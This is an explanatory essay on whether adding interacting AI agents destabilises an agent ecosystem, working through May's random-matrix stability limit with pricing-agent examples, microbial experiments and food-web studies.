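# Does adding more interacting AI agents make an ecosystem less stable?

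## What does it mean for a population of AI agents to be stable?

Ecologists call a community of species stable if its populations return to their usual sizes after a disturbance. In 1972 the ecologist Robert May showed that a large community whose species affect one another at random stops recovering when it has too many species, too many links between them, or links that are too strong. Many ecologists had thought that communities with more species were more stable. We can now ask whether a population of AI agents also becomes harder to keep stable as it grows. An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a large language model, that plans a step, carries it out with the tools it has, takes in the result and plans the next. An agent population is a set of such agents whose actions affect one another, whether or not they share a task or an owner.

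Few organisations set out to build a population of AI agents. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, asked firms about their practice and found that deliberate coordination between agents was still rare in mid-2026. But agents also interact without anyone planning it, as when two employees' assistants change the same calendar, contributors to an open-source project each send a coding agent into one codebase, or retailers' pricing agents react to competitors' live prices many times a day. Groups of language-model agents also operate in finance and on social media, according to *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026).

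Few evaluations of the 30 deployed agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) test the whole agent rather than the model inside it, and only three of the agents have documented tests by outsiders. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) reviewed 40 benchmarks in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* and argue that tests of single agents cannot predict collusion, cascading failures or leaks between agents. Bariach and Law (2026) likewise argue in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* that aligning each agent separately is not enough to predict how a population will behave.

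It is plausible that adding more interacting AI agents makes an ecosystem less stable, but people state this more confidently than the direct evidence supports. The security survey *SoK* (2026) points out that evaluations often show that a group of agents failed without showing that interaction contributed to the failure. Of 36 works on failures that have no single-agent counterpart, only 12 varied the relation between the agents to see whether it mattered. Another survey, *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), found that networks of agents use language models the most heavily but have the least analysis of their stability. Part of the trouble is that "stability" has several meanings, and May studied only one of them.

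### Equilibrium, disturbance and the community matrix

An equilibrium is a state that persists until something outside the system changes it. In a pond, it might be a certain number of perch and water fleas, with births balancing deaths. Among agents, it might be a set of prices that no pricing agent has reason to change, or a naming convention that every coding agent follows. A disturbance is a push away from that state, such as a cold week in the pond or a mistaken price in the market. A system is locally stable if it returns to its equilibrium after a small disturbance, and "stable" without further qualification means locally stable.

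For small pushes close to equilibrium, half the push produces very nearly half the response, so a single table of numbers, called the community matrix, can describe the whole system. The entry in row *i*, column *j* gives the effect of a small change in member *j* on the rate at which member *i* changes. The diagonal entries give each member's effect on itself.

*Topological structure and interaction strengths in model food webs* describes how to fill in the table for computer models of food webs. The modeler changes one population slightly while holding the others fixed, records how every species' growth rate changes, repeats this with smaller and smaller changes, and extrapolates to a change of size zero. In principle, the same procedure works on agents, by altering one agent's output slightly and measuring what the others do differently.

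A large community matrix has too many entries to discuss one by one, so theorists summarise it. *Bounds on transient instability for complex ecosystems* (2015) uses the usual four quantities:

- The number, *S*, counts the interacting species or agents.
- Connectance, *C*, is the share of possible links that exist. Ten agents have 90 possible one-way links, so if 18 of them exist, *C* is 0.2.
- Interaction strength, σ, is the standard deviation of the existing links. A plain average would not do, since helpful and harmful effects would cancel out.
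- Self-regulation, *d*, is the rate at which a member left alone returns to its own equilibrium. With *d* = 1, a deviation shrinks to about 37% of its size in one unit of time.

May's limit ties the four together: a large random system is stable only while σ√(*SC*) stays below *d*.

Whether a matrix is stable depends on its eigenvalues. Most disturbances change shape as they spread, with one member recovering while another is only beginning to react, but certain patterns keep their shape and only grow or shrink as a whole. Each of these patterns has an eigenvalue, which is its growth rate, so the pattern grows if the eigenvalue is positive and dies away if it is negative. A system of *S* members has *S* eigenvalues, and since an arbitrary disturbance will contain a little of every pattern, one positive eigenvalue is enough to make the equilibrium unstable. Eigenvalues can also be complex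 numbers, in which case the system oscillates. The real part then gives the rate of growth or decay, and the imaginary part determines how fast the system oscillates. Baron (2026), in *Random matrix theory*, puts May's model in this form. With self-regulation set to 1, the equilibrium is unstable if the interactions alone have an eigenvalue whose real part exceeds 1.

### Two agents

Take two pricing agents. Let *x* be the distance of the first agent's price from its usual level and *y* the same for the second. Each has self-regulation 1. The second affects the first with strength *a*, and the first affects the second with strength *b*:

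rate of change of *x* = −*x* + *ay*

rate of change of *y* = *bx* − *y*

The community matrix is then:

| | Change in agent 1 | Change in agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Effect on agent 1** | −1 | *a* |
| **Effect on agent 2** | *b* | −1 |

Suppose a pattern in which *x* and *y* stand in a fixed proportion and both grow at the rate λ. The first equation gives *ay* = (λ + 1)*x* and the second gives *bx* = (λ + 1)*y*. Multiplying the two and cancelling *xy* leaves *ab* = (λ + 1)², so the eigenvalues are

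λ = −1 ± √(*ab*).

With *a* = *b* = 0.5 they are −0.5 and −1.5. Both are negative, so the prices return to equilibrium. They return more slowly when both are too high, because each agent's high price slows the fall of the other's, and faster when one is too high and the other too low.

With *a* = *b* = 1.5 the eigenvalues are 0.5 and −2.5. If both prices drift up together, the deviation now doubles about every 1.4 units of time. Each agent on its own still returns to its usual price, so testing them separately would not reveal the instability, which comes from the loop between them. We cannot predict from the positive eigenvalue where the prices will end up, because the proportional rule stops holding far from equilibrium. They may settle at a new level, cycle or crash.

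In the third case, *a* = 1.5 and *b* = −1.5, so the first agent follows the second while the second moves against the first. Now *ab* is negative and the eigenvalues are −1 ± 1.5*i*, so the prices oscillate but return to their usual levels. If only the first price starts away from its usual level, then after 2.1 units of time it is on the other side of that level by about 12% of the original error, and the swings keep shrinking.

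### Agents that move in rounds

Prices in this example adjust continuously, but language-model agents mostly work in turns, each reading what the others have written before producing its own output. An update matrix *A* then turns the deviations of one round into those of the next. Disturbances die out when the spectral radius ρ(*A*), the largest absolute value among the eigenvalues of *A*, is below 1. The threshold is now 1 instead of 0 because an eigenvalue is a multiplier per round. A multiplier of 0.6 shrinks a deviation to 0.6 of its original size, then 0.36, then 0.216.

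If the same two agents move in rounds, and each goes all the way to the position that the other's last output calls for, the eigenvalues of *A* are ±√(*ab*). The pair with *a* = *b* = 0.5 still settles and the pair with *a* = *b* = 1.5 still diverges. But the opposed pair, which returned to equilibrium in continuous time, now has a spectral radius of 1.5, and its swings grow by half each round because each agent reacts to a position that the other has already left. If both agents go only halfway in each round, the spectral radius falls to about 0.9 and the opposed pair settles again, while the pair with *a* = *b* = 1.5 stays unstable at 1.25. Stability therefore depends partly on how far agents move before they observe each other again.

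A stable system of this sort can still magnify a shock. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) models a fleet in which every agent responds to the fleet's average with a given strength. At strength 0.6, a lasting shock of size 1 causes a further response of 0.6, then 0.36, and so on, which adds up to 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5. The fleet therefore settles at 2.5 times the displacement that the shock would have caused without interaction. Simulations with up to 2,048 agents gave a ratio of 2.49.

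### Other things that go by the name of stability

A system that recovers from a small push may not recover from a large one. In the common picture of a ball in a cup, local stability concerns the slope at the bottom, and survival of a large shock depends on the distance to the rim. *Network resilience* (2020) follows the ecologist C. S. Holling in separating these two properties, and uses his example of the Great Lakes commercial fisheries, which counted as stable because they varied little but were highly sensitive to human disruption. Holling used "resilience" for the capacity to survive large shocks, and the definition that *Resilience as pathway diversity* (2019) quotes includes the "ability to absorb change and disturbance". Other theorists use the word for recovery from a single shock near equilibrium, which is close to the opposite of Holling's meaning.

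Some of the work on language-model agents measures how large a shock a population can withstand. In the naming game, agents meet in pairs and try to pick the same name for something, until the population settles on a convention. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* treats the critical mass, the number of adversarial agents needed to overturn a settled convention, as key to stability. A convention might recover quickly from one dissenter and still be overturned by adversarial agents making up a tenth of the population. Eigenvalues would not reveal this vulnerability, because they describe only the response to small disturbances.

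Field ecologists usually call a population stable if its counts vary little over the years. *Resilience, reactivity and variability* (2015) says this practice differs from the theory because the theory is about recovery from a single shock, whereas real populations face a constant stream of shocks. The two agents above show how much the measures can differ. With *a* = *b* = 0.9 the eigenvalues are −0.1 and −1.9, so the pair is stable. But under steady random noise the variance of their summed deviation is ten times what it would be without interaction, because each error fades so slowly that later errors add to it. An observer who judged by the price record would call this market unstable.

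A fourth meaning of stability is persistence, the survival of all members. Local stability does not guarantee it, as *No complexity-stability relationship in natural communities* (2013) notes, because a large disturbance can remove species from a community that recovers from small ones. A community can also persist without local stability, as when predator and prey numbers cycle indefinitely without either species dying out.

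Studies of agents working together on a task tend to measure stability by whether results are consistent from run to run, which can be very misleading. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that output became less stable as the number of agents rose, then more stable again past a certain point because the groups had become so bad at the task that they failed every time. The paper calls this "pseudo-stability", which is a fair name if one cares about the task, although the results were in fact consistent.

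Policy documents use the term most broadly. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines "multi-agent stability" as resilience against failures that arise from interaction, including coordination failures, feedback loops and cascades. A growing feedback loop is an instability in May's sense, but a coordination failure need not be. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (2026) tested seven language models in simulated bank runs and similar situations, and found that decisions that protected the individual agent could cause collective failure. Once every depositor is withdrawing, none gains by leaving money in, so a bank run can be a stable equilibrium in the mathematical sense even though it is a bad outcome.

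### From species to agents

To carry May's reasoning over to agents, someone has to say what corresponds to what. The proposed translation runs as follows.

| In ecology | In an agent population | Natural or chosen? |
|---|---|---|
| Species | One agent, or all agents of one type | Chosen |
| Abundance | Level of activity, or adoption of a belief | Chosen |
| Interaction | Effect of one agent's output on another agent | Natural |
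| Self-regulation | Return to default behaviour when other agents do not interfere | Chosen |
| Disturbance | False message, faulty tool, altered instruction | Natural |

Of the ecological terms, interaction is the easiest to apply to AI agents. Reid and colleagues define a link between agents as any channel through which one affects another, such as a message, a structured request to a program or a file that both can edit. The community matrix also covers any channel, since it records only the sign and size of the effect. The size may be hard to express as a single number, however. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), an evaluation of how well agents persuade, deceive and coerce one another, found that these abilities depend heavily on context and vary with the pairing of models. The matrix can represent variation between pairs because it has a separate entry for each pair, but each entry is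 a fixed number, so it can't represent an effect that shifts during a conversation.

It is an open question what counts as a species among AI agents. A thousand running copies of one model could count as a thousand species or as one. May's limit contains the square root of *S*, the number of species, so this choice changes the calculated strain on the system by a factor of about 32 if everything else stays the same. It is also an open question what should stand in for abundance. Trades per hour suit a market, and the share of agents using a convention suits the naming game. The same population can be stable on one measure and unstable on another. For example, agents may keep posting at a constant rate while the content of their posts drifts further from where it began.

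Self-regulation is the hardest part of the model to match to something in agents. An animal population that grows too large runs short of food, which limits its growth whether or not other species are present. Agents have no built-in equivalent. Standing instructions, a check against an outside source, a spending cap or a person who restarts the agent might return it to its default behaviour. Each of these would give a different *d*, some perhaps close to zero. Anyone who applies May's limit to agents has to specify which mechanism applies, because the limit compares σ√(*SC*) with *d*.

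## Why did Robert May conclude that larger ecosystems are less stable?

In *Diversity/Complexity/Stability*, Dunne traces the belief that communities with more species are more stable to at least 1880, about as far back as ecology itself. Charles Elton and Eugene Odum, who wrote two of the field's standard textbooks, shared this belief. It also fit what naturalists saw, since animal numbers swung widely in the Arctic, where there are few species, and seemed steadier in the tropics.

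The clearest argument that communities are more stable when energy has more routes through the food web came from MacArthur (1955), in *Fluctuations of Animal Populations and a Measure of Community Stability*. He called a community stable if an abnormal number of one species has little effect on the others. Suppose ten kinds of predator eat mice, and mice become unusually common. The predators share the surplus, so none of them multiplies much. If mice become scarce instead, a predator with nine other foods can leave them alone without starving. MacArthur therefore measured stability by how many routes energy can take up through the food web and how evenly it is spread among them, an idea he took from Odum. The formula is −Σ *p* log *p*, where each *p* is the share of the energy that follows one route. A single food chain scores 0, and four equally used routes score log 4, or about 1.39.

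A community can score highly on this measure and still fail to recover from a disturbance, because the formula leaves out how strongly populations react to one another. MacArthur chose the formula because its score rises with the number of links, which seemed intuitively right. The paper also assumed that each population varies directly with its food supply. That assumption ignores overshooting, in which predators eat too much and then starve, and this kind of feedback causes instability in May's sense.

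### Gardner and Ashby's simulations

Mark Gardner and the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby used a computer to study the question and published a short paper in 1970. Gardner had already described the method in full in *Critical Degenerateness in Large Linear Systems* (1968). He filled matrices with random numbers. The diagonal entries lay between −1 and −0.1, so that each variable would settle if left alone. The other entries lay between −1 and 1, except for an adjustable share of zeros representing missing links. A program then checked whether each system was stable. An IBM 7094 took about 75 seconds to check one system of ten variables, and Gardner tested no larger systems.

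To be stable three times out of four, a system with two variables needed 12% of its possible links to be missing, a system with four needed 58%, and a system with ten needed 83%. The shift from unstable to stable also became more abrupt as the systems grew. A system with ten variables was almost certainly unstable if less than about 85% of its possible links were missing, and almost certainly stable if more were missing.

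Gardner attributed the instability to loops, through which a deviation in one variable can affect others and return to where it started. Without loops, influence runs only one way, from a first variable to a second and on to a third, so the first settles, then the second, and so on, however strong the links. Each extra link is likely to create more loops.

Gardner could only guess at larger systems, but he thought it plausible that the share of missing links needed for stability would level off. He tried a figure of 90%, which would mean that a system with fewer than 10% of its possible links could grow indefinitely and stay stable. In *On the synthesis of general systems*, Weintraub and Makridakis (1971) extended Ashby's work and found that the probability of stability falls exponentially as variables are added to a random linear system.

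### May's calculation

May was a physicist who had recently turned to ecology. His paper of August 1972 replaced the simulations with a formula for large systems.

May started from a community matrix like that of the two pricing agents, but with *S* members. Every diagonal entry is −*d*. Every other entry is zero with probability 1 − *C*, and otherwise a random number with average zero and standard deviation σ, as likely to be positive as negative. Once the entries are chosen, the system's behaviour is fully determined.

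Putting −*d* on the diagonal lowers every eigenvalue by *d*. We can therefore find the eigenvalues of the links alone and subtract *d* afterwards.

We can estimate the size of those eigenvalues by giving every member a random deviation of typical size 1 and calculating the total push that one member receives through its links. About *SC* other members affect it, and each contributes a push with variance σ². Since the pushes are independent, their variances add up to σ²*SC*, so the typical total push is the square root, σ√(*SC*). Feeding these pushes back through the links multiplies them by about the same factor again. After many passes the pattern with the largest eigenvalue dominates, so this factor must be roughly the size of that eigenvalue. May's own argument also multiplied the matrix by itself many times, using a method that the physicist Eugene Wigner had invented to study the energy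 levels of atomic nuclei.

That gives the size of the largest eigenvalue, but a complex number of a given size can point in any direction. The circular law settles this. It states that the eigenvalues of a large matrix of independent random entries fill a disc evenly. For the whole community matrix, as *Component response rate variation underlies the stability of highly complex finite systems* (2018) describes it, the disc has its centre at −*d* and a radius of σ√(*SC*). Its rightmost point is therefore at −*d* + σ√(*SC*), and the equilibrium is stable only if this is below zero:

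σ√(*SC*) < *d*

The formula has a square root because random pushes partly cancel. A hundred partners pushing in random directions have about ten times the effect of one, whereas a hundred pushing in the same direction would have a hundred times the effect. The formula changes if the average effect isn't zero, or if the effect of *i* on *j* tends to resemble the effect of *j* on *i*.

The same limit applies to agents that move in rounds. If each agent moves all the way to the position the others call for, the eigenvalues of the update matrix fill a disc around zero, and ρ(*A*) is σ√(*SC*)/*d*, which is below 1 when σ√(*SC*) < *d*. The size of the step does not change the threshold for large random systems, because the disc extends equally far in every direction. The opposed pair of pricing agents, by contrast, could be stable in continuous time and unstable in rounds.

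If *d* = 1, σ = 0.3 and *C* = 0.1, a system with 100 members has a radius of 0.3 × √10, or 0.95. It is barely stable, and its slowest pattern takes about 20 times as long to fade as the deviation of a member on its own. With 150 members, the radius is 1.16 and the system is unstable, with its fastest-growing pattern doubling about every 4.3 units of time. The stability limit is at *SC* = (1/0.3)², or 11.1, which corresponds to about 111 members. The individual members and the typical link strength are the same in both systems.

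Gardner's guess about larger systems was therefore wrong for this kind of matrix. The highest connectance a system can have and remain stable is (*d*/σ)²/*S*, which keeps falling as members join. The formula also implies that a community with four times the connectance is about as stable if its links are half as strong. May pointed out that the ecologist Ramón Margalef had observed that species in nature with many partners usually interact weakly with each one.

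The formula is an approximation that is more accurate for larger systems. For Gardner's ten-variable systems, with an average self-regulation of 0.55 and σ² of about a third, the formula gives a connectance limit of 9%, but the limit in the simulations was nearer 15%. Allesina and Tang (2011), in *Stability criteria for complex ecosystems*, generated 1,000 random matrices at each size and recorded the largest size at which at least half were stable. They found limits of 26, 72 and 109 species where the formula predicted 19, 64 and 100. May's limit is thus somewhat too low for small systems, and we should not expect it to be very precise for a team of five or ten agents.

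### Which features of the links matter

The derivation used only the average and variance of the links. When each member receives many independent pushes, their total has nearly the same distribution whatever the distribution of the individual pushes, as long as the variance is the same. Allesina and Tang confirmed this by drawing strengths from normal, uniform and gamma distributions with equal variance, and found that the choice of distribution made no difference in the random case.

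Suppose 90% of links have a strength of 0.1 and 10% have a strength of 0.9, with random signs. The average strength is only 0.18, but σ is still 0.3 and the limit is still about 111, because the strong links contribute 90% of the variance. Anyone who sampled a handful of links between agents would probably find only weak ones and greatly overestimate the limit.

The averaging fails if a few links outweigh all the rest. If link strengths follow a distribution with such heavy tails that its variance is infinite, there is no fixed σ to put into the formula. The strongest link keeps getting stronger as the system grows, and stability depends on the few strongest links. An agent population might come close to this if most agents barely influence one another but a few can rewrite other agents' instructions.

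It also fails if members have very few partners. If a member has three partners, one unusual partner makes up a third of its surroundings. Tarabolo, Dall'Asta and Mulet (2025), in *Sparse Interactions Reshape Stability in Random Lotka-Volterra Dynamics*, studied such networks using the Lotka-Volterra equations, a standard model of species that grow, limit their own growth and affect one another. In one version, they removed the randomness from the links, so every species competed equally hard with each of its partners. The shared equilibrium still broke up once the total competition on each species passed a threshold. By their formula, this threshold is 1.67 times a species' limitation of itself with ten partners, and 1.06 times with three. Past the threshold, species settled at different levels depending on where they had started, and under much stronger competition a growing share died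 out. This transition doesn't occur in models where every species interacts with every other, so a calculation based on those models would miss it.

### What "adding" members means

May's formula contains *S* only in the product *SC*, which is the average number of partners, so the common summary "larger systems are less stable" does not always hold. Baron also says that stability depends on the number of interactions per species rather than the number of species. Whether adding members makes a system less stable therefore depends on how the links change as they join. The table gives the radius in three cases, all starting from the 100 members above, with *d* = 1 as the limit.

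| Members | 10% of possible links exist | Ten partners each | 10% of possible links exist, strength falls as 1/*S* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 150 | 1.16 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| 400 | 1.90 | 0.95 | 0.47 |
| 1,000 | 3.00 | 0.95 | 0.30 |

If connectance stays fixed, adding species gives each existing species more links, and the radius grows with the square root of *S*. If each species keeps ten links regardless of the system's size, the radius does not grow. If connectance stays fixed but links weaken in proportion to 1/*S*, the radius shrinks and the larger system is more stable.

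An analysis of any agent population should therefore start with how the number and strength of each agent's links change when another agent joins. In a shared channel where every agent reads and reacts to every message, connectance stays at 1, so the population fits the first case unless agents respond less strongly to each message as the number of messages grows. Coding agents that each exchange work with the same few other agents are closer to the second case. A pricing agent that follows the average of its competitors' prices gives each competitor a weight of about 1/*S*, as in the third case.

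MacArthur and May disagree less than it seems once we make these distinctions. MacArthur claimed that adding species makes a community more stable if each species still eats the same number of prey species, and in that case May's radius does not grow. He also claimed that wider diets are stabilising. May's formula contradicts this if σ is fixed, but a predator that eats ten kinds of prey probably takes less of each than one that eats two. If its links weaken in proportion to the number of partners, the radius falls as the diet widens. *Stability of large complex systems* likewise concludes that both were right in some sense. Under reasonable assumptions about how interaction strength scales, more complex systems recover better from disturbances, but small changes to the system itself are more likely to alter its behaviour.

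The second and third cases in the table are less safe than they appear, because the number of partners can vary widely around the average of ten. Baron corrects for this variation by multiplying the squared radius by 1 + *s*², where *s*² is the variance in the number of partners divided by the square of the average. If half the members have five partners and half have fifteen, *s*² is 0.25 and the radius rises from 0.95 to about 1.06, which makes the system unstable even though the average is still ten. A population could become unstable this way if newcomers mostly connect to agents that already have many partners.

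A few strongly interacting pairs can also make a large sparse system unstable. Two members that affect each other with strengths *a* and *b* are unstable on their own if *ab* exceeds 1. If links run both ways and their strengths follow a normal distribution with σ = 0.3, such a pair is very unlikely among 1,000 members with ten partners each, but we should expect several among a million members with the same number of partners.

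Weakening the links removes only the random part of their influence. In the simulated financial fleet described earlier, each link became weaker as the fleet grew, but the fleet still magnified a lasting shock because all the links pushed in the same direction.

### Whether the equilibrium exists

May assumed that the system had an equilibrium in which every species has a positive abundance, which ecologists call a feasible equilibrium. He asked whether this equilibrium was stable but did not show that it existed.

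A community can pass the stability test and fail this one. Take two species in the Lotka-Volterra model that would each settle at an abundance of 1 alone. The second harms the first with strength −1.5, and the first helps the second with strength 0.5. At an equilibrium with both present, their abundances satisfy

*x* = 1 − 1.5*y*

*y* = 1 + 0.5*x*

The eigenvalues of the interaction table, with −1 on the diagonal, are −1 ± 0.87*i*, which meets the condition for stability. But the solution is *x* = −0.29 and *y* = 0.86, and a population can't be negative. Instead, the first species dies out and the second settles at 1.

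The objection is serious, since a large random community will usually have some species with negative solutions, but it changes what May's limit applies to more than it refutes the limit. Baron shows that after some species die out, stability in the Lotka-Volterra model depends on the links among the survivors, which must satisfy a condition much like May's. If 60 of the 150 species in the earlier example died out, the remaining 90 would have a radius of 0.90 and could be stable. In this model, May's limit restricts how many species can coexist in a stable equilibrium, and a community that starts with too many may fall below the limit by losing some.

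For agents, the corresponding requirement is a steady state in which every agent is still active. If a team has stopped consulting one of its agents, or a pricing agent has lost all its customers, the population that matters for stability is smaller than the number of programs running. There may also be no steady state, for instance if agents keep extending a shared document, and then May's limit does not apply.

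### Guarantees for particular systems

We can use May's limit to judge whether a system is likely to be stable when we know its links only statistically. If we know each link, we can sometimes prove that the system is stable no matter how many members it has.

The simplest way to show that a system is stable uses Gershgorin's disc theorem, which draws one disc for each row of a matrix. The disc's centre is the diagonal entry, and its radius is the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in the row. Every eigenvalue lies in at least one of these discs. A system is therefore stable if, for every member, the total strength of its incoming links is less than its self-regulation. Under this condition, the largest deviation at any moment must shrink, because no partner deviates more and their combined push is therefore weaker than the member's own self-regulation.

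This guarantee holds whether or not the links are random, but its condition is strict. Ten incoming links of strength 0.3 add up to 3, far above a self-regulation of 1, so they fail it. May's formula gives a radius of 0.95, which is below 1, because random signs cancel. To satisfy Gershgorin's condition, ten equal links would each have to be weaker than 0.1. Meeting the condition is enough to ensure stability, but many stable systems fail it.

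In *Stability of large dynamical systems using Gershgorin Disc Theorem*, Patil and Meena (2026) compared the bound with actual eigenvalues in model networks of 2,000 members, where a few members had very many links. In one stable network, the leading eigenvalue was −0.60 and the bound was −0.24, so the bound correctly established stability. In an unstable network, the leading eigenvalue was 11 and the bound was 351. In each network they plotted, the leading eigenvalue lay in the disc of the most connected member. This suggests checking the most connected agent first when links are unevenly distributed across an agent population.

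Thorne (2026), in *Will a Large Complex System be Stable?*, uses a less demanding method that goes back to the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov in 1892. We look for a single measure of total deviation, such as a weighted sum of squares, that shrinks at every moment whatever the disturbance. If one exists, the system must return to equilibrium. For the opposed pricing agents, with *a* = 1.5 and *b* = −1.5, plain *x*² + *y*² will do. Its rate of change is

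2*x*(−*x* + 1.5*y*) + 2*y*(−1.5*x* − *y*) = −2(*x*² + *y*²)

The two interaction terms cancel however strong the links are, as long as the links are equal and opposite. In general, with this plain sum of squares, only the average of the two effects within each pair matters. Thorne shows that the system is stable if the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of these averages is below the weakest self-regulation of any member.

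Giving members different weights lets us prove stability for more systems, and adding terms that combine members lets us prove it for every locally stable system. A computer can search for suitable weights efficiently. The method also gives a guaranteed rate of recovery, and it allows self-regulation to differ between members, whereas May gave them all the same *d*. *Component response rate variation underlies the stability of highly complex finite systems* argues that a related kind of variation, in how fast members respond, keeps some systems stable that would otherwise be too large.

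Thorne presents the method as countering the broad conclusion that complexity reduces stability, but also says that it does not negate May's result. The second description seems better to me, because the paper derives conditions under which a large system is stable but doesn't estimate how often real communities meet them or apply them to any actual community. Using the conditions on an agent population would also require knowing every link, and a thousand agents have 999,000 possible one-way links. May's limit requires only *S*, *C*, σ and *d*.

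## Do living communities obey May's limit?

To test May's limit directly, an ecologist would have to change the number of species or the strength of their interactions and keep everything else the same. Nobody can do that to a forest. It is easier with bacteria, because a researcher can mix chosen species in a small well of liquid and watch many generations pass within days.

### Bacteria in the laboratory

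Bacteria interact more strongly when they have more food, as Ratzke, Barrere and Gore showed in *Strength of species interactions determines biodiversity and stability in microbial communities* (2020). Well-fed bacteria grow more and cause larger changes in the acidity of the liquid around them, which harms species suited to a different acidity. The team grew eight soil species, filtered out the cells, and regrew each species in the liquid the others had left behind. Liquid from poorly fed cultures slowed growth, mostly because the food had run out, and fresh nutrients eased the effect. Liquid from well-fed cultures often stopped growth completely, and fresh nutrients didn't help.

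Next they grew all 28 pairs for five days. Many pairs that coexisted with little food failed to coexist with plenty, because one species drove out the other or both died. A buffer, which holds acidity steady, prevented these losses. Whole communities from compost, a flowerpot and a backyard behaved similarly. With plenty of food, they kept fewer species, jumped between states rather than changing smoothly, and fluctuated more in total biomass.

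Stronger interactions therefore reduced both diversity and stability. Even the pairs became less stable, so the loss of diversity can't have destabilised the larger communities. Someone who only surveyed these communities would have found that the diverse ones were also the stable ones, and might have concluded that diversity causes stability.

Jiliang Hu and colleagues in the same laboratory then varied the number of species as well. Their experiment, published in *Science* in 2022, used communities of 2 to 48 species and again strengthened their interactions by adding food, as MIT News reported in *What drives ecosystems to instability?*. With few species and weak interactions, all species coexisted at steady numbers. With more species or stronger interactions, some species died out and the rest stayed steady. When either increased further, the populations fluctuated persistently.

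*Collective dynamical regimes predict invasion success and impacts in microbial communities* (2025), a follow-up by Hu, Barbier and colleagues, gives a better idea of how sharp the boundary is. They assembled 17 communities with plenty of food, each from 20 species picked at random from a library of 80. Every day they diluted the cultures and added back a trace of every species. Eight communities kept fluctuating and nine settled down, even though all 17 had the same number of species and the same food. None of the communities given little food fluctuated. Species number and interaction strength thus seem to determine how likely a community is to be stable, but they don't determine whether any particular one will be.

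The same study tested what happens when one more species arrives. After six days the team added a species from outside and checked six days later whether it had established itself:

| Community | Successful invasions |
|---|---|
| 12 species, little food | 85% |
| 20 species, little food | 56% |
| 20 species, plenty of food, fluctuating | 8 of 61 trials |
| 20 species, plenty of food, steady | 1 of 60 trials |

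Newcomers succeeded less often in communities that started with more species or interacted more strongly. But newcomers that did get into strongly interacting communities changed total biomass by a factor of 2.9 on average, compared with 1.15 in weakly interacting ones. Agent populations may lack this resistance to newcomers, since an operator who adds an agent to a team doesn't usually let the other agents drive it out.

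These experiments are good evidence that size and interaction strength together make a community more likely to fluctuate, but they don't test May's formula exactly. Nobody measured the community matrices. Most of the interactions were competitive, so their average wasn't the zero that May assumed, and extra food probably raised both the average and the spread.

### Microbiomes and food webs

If May's limit constrains natural communities, few should have both many species and many links. Yogev Yonatan and colleagues looked for this pattern in microbes from different sites on the human body and from sea sponges in different places. In *Complexity–stability trade-off in empirical microbial ecosystems* (2022), they report a pronounced trade-off between the number of species and effective connectance.

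Connectance was hard to estimate, because such data can cover thousands of kinds of microbe but only dozens of samples. *Human and sponge microbial communities exhibit a stability-complexity tradeoff* instead uses an indirect measure, which compares the abundances of the gut microbe species that two people share. If species affect one another, people with more similar sets of species should also have more similar abundances of the shared ones. Otherwise, those abundances should differ by about the same amount however many species the two people have in common. The steepness of this relation serves as a stand-in for connectance. This measure is imperfect, since people with similar diets could have similar species and similar abundances even if the microbes didn't affect one another.

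Calvo, Roig and colleagues (2026), in *Microbiome association diversity reflects proximity to the edge of instability*, tried to measure how close microbial communities come to May's limit. In their model, the covariances between species' abundances become more spread out as a community nears instability, so they used that spread to estimate how close each community was. On a scale where 1 is the limit, communities from seawater, rivers, lakes and glaciers scored between 0.93 and 0.97. Gut communities averaged about 0.86 in healthy people, 0.77 in people with ulcerative colitis and 0.74 in people with Crohn's disease. If these figures are right, being close to the limit is not in itself a sign of poor health.

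But we can't use these scores to show that communities obey the limit, because the formula behind them assumes a stable community and can't return a value above 1. The model also assumes that all the covariance comes from interactions. Species that respond to the same changes in temperature or diet would also vary together, which would make a community look closer to the limit than it is.

Food webs fit May's limit less well. Jacquet, Moritz and colleagues (2016), in *No complexity–stability relationship in empirical ecosystems*, built community matrices for 116 food webs of 6 to 54 species from published data on diets, biomass and growth. They had no data on self-regulation, so they calculated how much of it each web would need to be stable. By May's formula, this amount should equal σ√(*SC*), but in the real webs it showed no relation to the number of species, connectance or interaction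 strength.

The team then altered the matrices to find out why. Real food webs have many very weak links and a few strong ones. When the researchers replaced these link strengths with normally distributed ones and kept σ the same, more complex webs did need more self-regulation, and complexity explained 64% of the variation. Removing the correlation between a predator's effect on its prey and the prey's effect on the predator also made more complex webs need more self-regulation, but complexity then explained only 20% of the variation.

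Allesina and Tang's finding that the distribution of strengths makes no difference applies to large random matrices, in which each species receives many independent effects. Jacquet and colleagues' webs were much smaller, and groups of two to five species often produced the most extreme eigenvalues. Many teams of AI agents are also this small, so a single strongly interacting pair could affect stability more than the team's average connectance does.

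The webs with more species and links also tended to have weaker interactions, which offset part of their complexity. Feng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Mediating role of food web structure in linking diversity to multidimensional stability*, found a similar offset in 217 marine food webs. Webs with more groups of species had a smaller share of their possible links. Sparser webs lost less biomass when the researchers simulated random deaths, and they recovered more of it within a year. Unlike Jacquet and colleagues, they found that larger webs had lower local stability, although weaker interactions made up for some of the difference. Both teams used the same kind of food-web model but disagree about local stability, so I wouldn't treat either result as settling the question.

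### What happens past the limit

In models that allow extinction, a community that grows too complex usually loses a few species first, and those losses can keep the rest stable. May's limit therefore doesn't necessarily mark the point where a community collapses, though it is sometimes read that way.

Pettersson, Savage and Nilsson Jacobi, in *Predicting Collapse of Complex Ecological Systems*, simulated 100 species with half of all possible links and gradually raised σ. With self-regulation at 1, May's limit for this community is σ = 0.14, but the first species died out well before that. Each species would settle at an abundance of 1 if left alone, but its roughly 50 partners push it up or down at random. Abundances therefore spread around 1 with a standard deviation of about σ√(*SC*), the same quantity that appears in May's limit. The least abundant of 100 species is typically about 2.5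 standard deviations below the average, so it reaches zero when σ√(*SC*) is about 0.4. This corresponds to a σ of about 0.06, or 40% of May's limit.

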